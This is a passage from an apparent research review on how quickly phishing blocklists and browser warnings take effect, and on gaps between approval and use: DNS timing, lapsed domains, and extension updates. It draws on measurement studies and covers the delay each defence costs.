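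Google's list caught 92.9% of the simplest sites on desktop computers, typically within 56 minutes of a site being reported. Microsoft's SmartScreen caught about as many but took roughly three to four hours, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. When the sites used common methods to hide from automated checks, Google's average delay rose to as much as three hours. Blocklists never caught some of the more elaborate sites.

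Firefox showed its warnings about ten minutes later than Chrome, although both used Google's list. The researchers suspect that a difference in caching caused the delay. On phones, Chrome and Safari showed warnings for only 57.8% of the simplest sites.

These delays are measured from the report, but victims may arrive much earlier. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) counts victims' visits using the records of the company being imitated. Many phishing pages load images from that company or send victims to its real website afterwards, so the visits appear in its records. The study used a year of these records from a large financial company, including 4.8 million visits linked to known customers. The method covered about 39% of the known phishing hosts that imitated the company.

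The average phishing attack lasted 21 hours from first victim to last, and anti-phishing organisations detected it about nine hours in. By then, 63% of the people whose accounts were later compromised had visited the site. A browser that received every verdict instantly could have helped only the remaining 37%, and protecting the others would have required earlier detection.

Warnings worked well once they reached people, but they took hours to have their full effect. One hour after detection, attacks were still 72% as effective as before. This fell to 44% after two hours and below 10% after seven. The largest tenth of attacks accounted for 89% of victims.

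A late verdict could still prevent some of the harm. Of the known customers who visited, at least 7.4% later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average 5.2 days after the visit. The earliest came within an hour, but in most cases the company had time to secure the account.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies suggest that many phishing sites never get a verdict. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) followed 286,237 phishing addresses for five months, revisiting each every 30 minutes. The addresses came from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body that collects reports. After detection, sites stayed online for a median of 5.5 hours and an average of 54 hours.

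Google's list included only 18.4% of the addresses. The median delay before listing was 5.8 hours, but a few very late listings pulled the average up to 4.5 days. Lee and colleagues report that 84% of sites had gone offline before Google detected them. Judging from one passage, though, they seem to have compared the sites' lifetimes with that 4.5-day average instead of with each site's own listing time. If so, the true share could be much lower.

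Lee and colleagues used the stored list, so their results don't measure Chrome's real-time check. The results also don't contradict Google's ten-minute figure, because the study could include only sites that lasted long enough for somebody to report them to APWG, and visits every 30 minutes are too far apart to measure a ten-minute lifetime.

The low coverage seems to come largely from failing to find the sites. In *PhishTime*, Google's list caught 98.1% of test sites reported only to APWG but 16.2% of those reported only to PayPal. According to Lee and colleagues, Google no longer had access to APWG's data, or perhaps never had direct access.

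*ReDence* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on websites that appeared in October 2026. The reviewer investigated about 553,000 sites and flagged 4,054, and people confirmed 4,042 of those as scams. Chrome's stricter "Enhanced protection" mode, which adds AI checks, showed warnings for 16.3% of these scams at first and 33.0% within a week. The researchers had reported every site, which may have raised the second figure.

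Chrome initially caught 44.1% of sites that stole passwords but only 7.9% of other scams, such as fake shops and job offers. Password theft made up less than a quarter of the sample, so a test limited to it would have made Chrome look far better. The sample also contained only scams that *ReDence*'s own reviewer had found, so it left out any that Chrome catches but the reviewer misses. The reviewer probably missed some, since one of 2,000 randomly sampled sites it had cleared was a scam. That suggests about 270 misses in total, though an estimate based on a single case is very rough.

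On a separate test set, the AI reviewer had an F1 score of 97 and took a median of 44 seconds per site. A reviewer that read only the web address scored 25 and took 1.2 seconds. No browser could hold back a page for 44 seconds, so the slower reviewer would have to check sites in advance or while the page is open. If it checked while the page was open, Google's argument about passwords would fail, because a user could easily type one in 44 seconds.

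Defenders can also get ahead of attackers by applying one verdict to a whole campaign. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes an AI system that starts from one phishing address and writes rules to catch related ones. It found 77,391 addresses that weren't in the original data, and 80.5% of them were later flagged by at least one of 90 security tools. This is weak confirmation, since a single overcautious tool would be enough. The rules flagged none of the top-ranked websites, but those are the easiest to recognise as harmless. Like any verdict cache with a broad key, such a rule needs testing on harmless sites that resemble the harmful ones.

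### Things that change after approval

A browser can also open something other than what it approved. To load a website, it must look up the numerical address of the site's server. Gal, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, timed this lookup against Chrome's safety check. In 160 of 203 page loads, the final address arrived after the connection for the safety check had closed. The median lag was about 70 to 80 milliseconds, and the longest was nearly 2.5 seconds.

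An attacker who could tamper with the lookup might use that interval to send the browser to a different server. Gal and colleagues timed encrypted connections and couldn't see the verdicts, so their result is evidence of a gap but doesn't show that such an attack works.

Longer gaps arise when a domain name changes hands. Many systems give people rights once they prove that they control a name such as example.com. Maven Central, a public library of Java software, lets them publish components under that name. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) links the name to a cryptocurrency wallet. Certificate authorities issue certificates that browsers use to confirm they have reached the right site. If the owner lets the name lapse, these systems may still accept the old proof.

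Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese (2026), in *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, measured how often this happens.

| System | When it checks control of the name | Stale approvals |
|---|---|---|
| ENS, older method | Once | 24% |
| Maven Central | Once | 15% |
| Web certificates for new domains | Once, and the certificate expires | 2.7% |
| ENS, newer method | At every use | None, by design |

The systems differ in other ways, and the certificate figure covers only newly created domains, so expiry may not explain the whole difference. But expiry seems to be what ends most stale certificates, because the authorities revoked only 4.3% of them. An operator who relies on somebody noticing a change and cancelling the approval should expect to miss most cases.

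Stale approvals don't necessarily lead to attacks. The researchers found 214 Maven Central names under which someone had published software after the domain was registered again, but some of those publishers may be honest new owners. The researchers also describe an actual attack, in which the attacker bought a company whose WordPress plugins had more than 20,000 active installations, then published updates containing a backdoor (hidden access for the attacker). The users had approved software from the old owner, and their approval carried over to the new one.

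Browser extensions carry the same risk. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) describes "bait-and-switch" updates, which make an extension harmful after it has gained approval and users. It cites a spyware campaign that affected millions of people using Chrome and Edge. That figure shows how much damage one campaign can do, but estimating the general risk of updates would require the share of approved extensions that later turn harmful.

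There is much less evidence on AI agents than on phishing. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) tested agents on 66 tasks in *Mind the Gap* and, by combining three defences, reduced the share of runs with a check-to-use weakness from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only two papers on the problem. Tests on 66 tasks can show that the weakness exists, but measuring how often attackers exploit it takes records of real attacks, like those available for hundreds of thousands of phishing sites.

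### What the defences cost in delay

Tying an approval to exact content takes less computing than any other defence, as long as the content stays the same. A computer can hash a typical file in a fraction of a second and compare the result with the approved version's hash. Maven Central also never alters a component after publication. But many programs automatically download the newest version, and a check of version 1.0 does not cover version 1.1.

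Exact matching also works badly for websites. Gal and colleagues suggest tying a safety verdict to the server's final address, or checking again if the address arrives late. Lee and colleagues found that 99.8% of the network addresses behind phishing sites belonged to large hosting and delivery networks, which serve many legitimate sites too, so a matching address is weak evidence that a site is safe. A second check would add its full delay to the page load.

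Reviewing every software change closes the gap between check and use, but delays each update. If an extension has two updates a month and each review takes two days, its users would spend about four days a month without the latest version, and some of those updates would fix security holes. Reviewing only the changed lines is faster but, as with OpenAI's code reviewer, misses more.

Short expiry times usually don't delay users, because software can renew an approval in the background, but they require more reviews. Cutting a certificate's life from 90 days to 45 doubles the number of renewals and, by the staleness formula given earlier, roughly halves the stale share when that share is small. A shorter life also leaves less time to repair a failed renewal service before valid approvals expire.

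Checking at the moment of use leaves the least time for a site to change after the check, but it adds a lookup every time. Chrome avoids much of that delay by using caches and loading pages during the check, but both measures reopen a small gap. For example, if an attacker takes over a site on the known-safe list, Chrome will skip the real-time check until the list changes. A check at the moment of use also depends on up-to-date records. It would have found nothing for the 63% of victims in *Sunrise to Sunset* who arrived before anyone had detected the site.

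### Overload and failure

Chrome has a fallback for when the real-time check is slow or fails. After several failures in a row, Chrome stops sending requests for a while and uses the stored list instead. Pages keep opening, and the drop in requests helps a struggling server recover. Card networks' stand-in processing works much the same way.

The fallback is weakest against the sites that led Google to introduce real-time checks. By the earlier calculation, a stored list leaves 83–92% of visits to a site that lasts ten minutes unprotected. Chrome also falls back when it can't reach the privacy server, so a company whose firewall blocks that server could leave its staff on the older protection indefinitely. Google doesn't say how long the fallback lasts or how often it happens, so outsiders can't tell how much protection users lose or whether attackers ever cause it.

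Attackers could also try to flood a blocklist with false reports. *PhishTime* reports that some anti-phishing systems filter submissions for this reason, and the researchers spaced out their own to avoid sending too many at once. Filtering keeps the queue short, but a bank that reports hundreds of phishing sites in one morning may be mistaken for an attacker.

An apparent breakdown during *PhishTime* suggests how an overloaded reviewer might look from outside. In September 2019, Google's list caught only 64.8% of the simplest test sites, compared with 98–100% in the other five rounds. The researchers traced the drop to what seemed to be a failure in PayPal's detection system, which PayPal then fixed. Yet the median delay that month was 50 minutes, within the usual range of 44 to 86. The median included only sites that eventually got a verdict, so anyone who tracked speed alone would have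 missed that about a third of the sites went unlisted.
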